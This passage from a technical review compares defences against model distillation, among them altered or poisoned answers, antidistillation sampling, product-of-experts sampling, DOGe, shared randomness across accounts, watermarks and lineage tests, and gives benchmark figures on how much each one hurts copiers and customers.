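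The effect depends on how the copier chooses queries. On the medical test, agreement fell by 7.8 points when each query built on the last answer, and by 4.4 points when the copier picked uncertain prompts from a pool, which is closer to the methods described earlier. It hardly fell when the queries were fixed in advance. In the hardest test against a copier who knew about the trap, agreement fell by 1.1 points, less than the 1.4-point standard deviation between runs.

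### Giving away less in each answer

Changing the answers affects copiers who escape detection, but it can also affect every customer. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine simple changes with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family, training the student on 10,000 answers each time. The table gives the strongest version of each kind of change, with accuracy in per cent.

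| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher as customers see it, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Another model rewords them freely | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% are deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Most of the changes hurt customers more than the copier. The clearest case is wrong answers, which lowered a customer's mathematics score by 18 points and the student's by about one. Only removing the reasoning greatly weakened the student, and it didn't affect programming.

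The 12.6% is strange, however, because deleting the reasoning after the teacher has solved a problem should leave the final answer, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. The fall from 78.4% suggests that the procedure also lost most of the correct answers, or left them in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The student would then have trained on damaged answers, which may explain part of its fall. Commercial providers already hide full reasoning or replace it with summaries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students still learned something from such summaries.

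### Choosing words that teach less

A more precise approach changes which words the teacher picks. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) balances two aims at every token: the token should be likely under the original teacher, and it should make the text poor training material. The provider doesn't know the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Allouah and colleagues show that this method approximates a general rule,

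$$p_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)},$$

where $v$ is the value of answer $y$ to a student and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the first has any training value, with $\lambda v = 1$. Its probability falls to 0.36.

Antidistillation sampling estimates $v$ from how much training on the text would improve the stand-in, which takes a lot of computation. Allouah and colleagues propose using disagreement instead, with $v = \log p_{\text{teacher}} - \log p_{\text{stand-in}}$. The rule then becomes a mixture of the two models, which they call a product of experts:

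$$p_{\text{released}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{stand-in}}^{\,\lambda}.$$

If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the stand-in gives them 0.2 and 0.8, a $\lambda$ of 0.65 cuts the first word's probability from 0.8 to 0.4. The provider is then removing the disagreement that a trainer selects prompts to find.

The tests of both defences used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. A passive student trained on all answers equally, while an adaptive student gave more weight to the answers that helped it most. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

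| Test | Defence | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9 times |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6 times |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 times |
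| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 times |

Antidistillation sampling looks very effective against a passive student on GSM8K, where the student loses 23 points and the customer loses five. An adaptive student loses only about five points, roughly the same as the customer. That student only reweighted answers it already had, so a more capable one might lose even less. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that further training with reinforcement learning can also undo such protection.

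Accuracy also doesn't measure everything customers pay for. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence must also keep the reasoning fluent and usable. Allouah and colleagues had a language model grade whether a reader could follow and check each step, and the product of experts scored closer to the undefended teacher than antidistillation sampling did. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning to try to limit the damage.

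### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its answers

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer. The training rewards correct answers and, within the reasoning, a large KL divergence from what small models would write. This is nearly the reverse of the product of experts, which pulls the teacher towards the small model. The disagreement DOGe creates contains nothing worth learning, so it could also mislead a trainer who uses the student–teacher gap on earlier calls to choose the next prompts.

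One protected 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a science test. A student from Google's Gemma family that learned from this teacher scored 22.7 points lower than a comparison student on GSM8K and 39.0 lower on common-sense questions. The paper describes the comparison student in one place as trained on the unprotected teacher's answers and in another as untrained, so it's unclear what these losses measure. When the weight on divergence was raised to a little over three times the default, the teacher's and student's scores both fell to almost zero. Protected reasoning typically contained more doubt and repeated checking, and in a rare failure it mixed languages and inserted meaningless words before reaching the right answer.

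In trace rewriting, the teacher is unchanged, but a language model rewrites each finished answer before the customer receives it. Allouah and colleagues found that this rewriting can make the reasoning considerably worse.

The October 2026 benchmark tested all three methods on 1,000 answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The figures are the students' average accuracy in per cent.

| How the copier trains | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
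|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Only one loss exceeds about one point, and two students did slightly better with a defence than without. DOGe's very large effect didn't reappear. These students may have learned little from 1,000 answers, which would leave little for any defence to take away. The exception was the QEDKS student, which lost 3.5 points under antidistillation sampling, more than half of its lead over plain training. That fits the idea that a defence does most harm where students learn most from the answers, though it is a single result.

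### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) controls the source of the random numbers a language model uses to choose among likely words, while leaving the probability of every answer unchanged. The provider groups queries by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers.

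For example, suppose two accounts each ask their first question about loan interest. Both answers use the same random numbers, so they are likely to be similar. If one account asks a second question on the subject, it gets fresh numbers. Someone with one account therefore receives answers with the usual quality and variety, while someone with 50 accounts pays for many near-duplicates. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, the bound on the student's generalisation error for $K$ accounts with $T$ answers each shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger than usual.

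In the experiments, the copier collected answers to ten wordings of each question from a 397-billion-parameter teacher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student's GSM8K score rose from 43.6% to 73.4% with ordinary sampling, but only to 62.7% with shared randomness. Across five combinations of student and test, the copier still got between 56% and 81% of the improvement it got with ordinary sampling.

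This defence is well suited to ten wordings of one question, as it would be to the repeated variations of one prompt that Anthropic reported. Diao and colleagues expect less protection when a copier's questions cover many subjects, because fewer of the questions then share random numbers. An honest organisation that sends similar questions from many accounts, such as a research group evaluating the model, would also get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such customers a separate route without shared randomness.

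Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make answers less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more selective approach, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This spares most customers but makes false alarms more serious. In the earlier example, 30 falsely flagged windows of 1,500 queries each would mean altered answers to 45,000 honest queries. An authorised distiller whose queries were among them could train on the altered answers without learning of the mistake.

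### Testing the finished copy

If a copier has already trained and released a student, the provider may want to prove where it came from. A watermark is a secret statistical pattern in the teacher's answers, and a student trained on them may inherit it. In one common scheme, a secret key marks a different quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the teacher picks favoured tokens slightly more often. An unrelated model should use about 250 favoured tokens in every 1,000. If a suspect model uses 300, and the tokens count as independent, a count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 5,000.

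The benchmark tested three such schemes on students trained with and without watermarked answers, and none was reliable. In one, Radioactivity, a small p-value is evidence of copying. The plainly trained student had a p-value of 0.32 with the watermark and 0.36 without it, so the test found almost no sign of the watermark. The QEDKS student had a p-value of about one in 40 million with the watermark and almost the same value without it. A provider relying on this test would therefore have accused the owner of the QEDKS student trained without the watermark, even though the pattern the test looks for was not in the answers.

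The other two schemes, ADFP and GINSEW, did little better. ADFP found no usable signal in any student, and GINSEW's signal became stronger for two kinds of student and weaker for the third. The benchmark also tested attempts to remove the marks before training. Removal always made the students less faithful to the teacher and lowered their accuracy by 0.1 to 11 points. Because there was so little inherited signal to remove, these results are better evidence of how removal harms the student than of how durable the marks are.

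A lineage test needs no watermark. The one in the benchmark, DuFFin, asks the teacher and the suspect the same questions and counts how often they choose the same option. On 508 questions, the copies agreed with the teacher 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of the time. Four models that hadn't trained on the teacher's answers agreed with it 27.8%, 36.0%, 54.7% and 70.5% of the time. Of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with one of these four models, the copy scored higher in only two, which is worse than guessing.

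Three of the four models that had not copied the teacher belong to its Qwen family, and one of them was the starting point for all three copies. The test seems to have detected similarity within the family more than copying. The fourth, a Mistral model, agreed 36.0% of the time, less than the QEDKS copy but more than the other two copies.

Agreement between a suspected copy and the provider's model is weak evidence of copying if most good models answer the question correctly. A provider could look for prompts on which its model differs from unrelated models, particularly those where it makes an unusual mistake, and check whether the suspect gives the same answer. The provider would then also be selecting queries by disagreement. This test might still miss a copy made for one narrow skill unless some of the prompts tested that skill.
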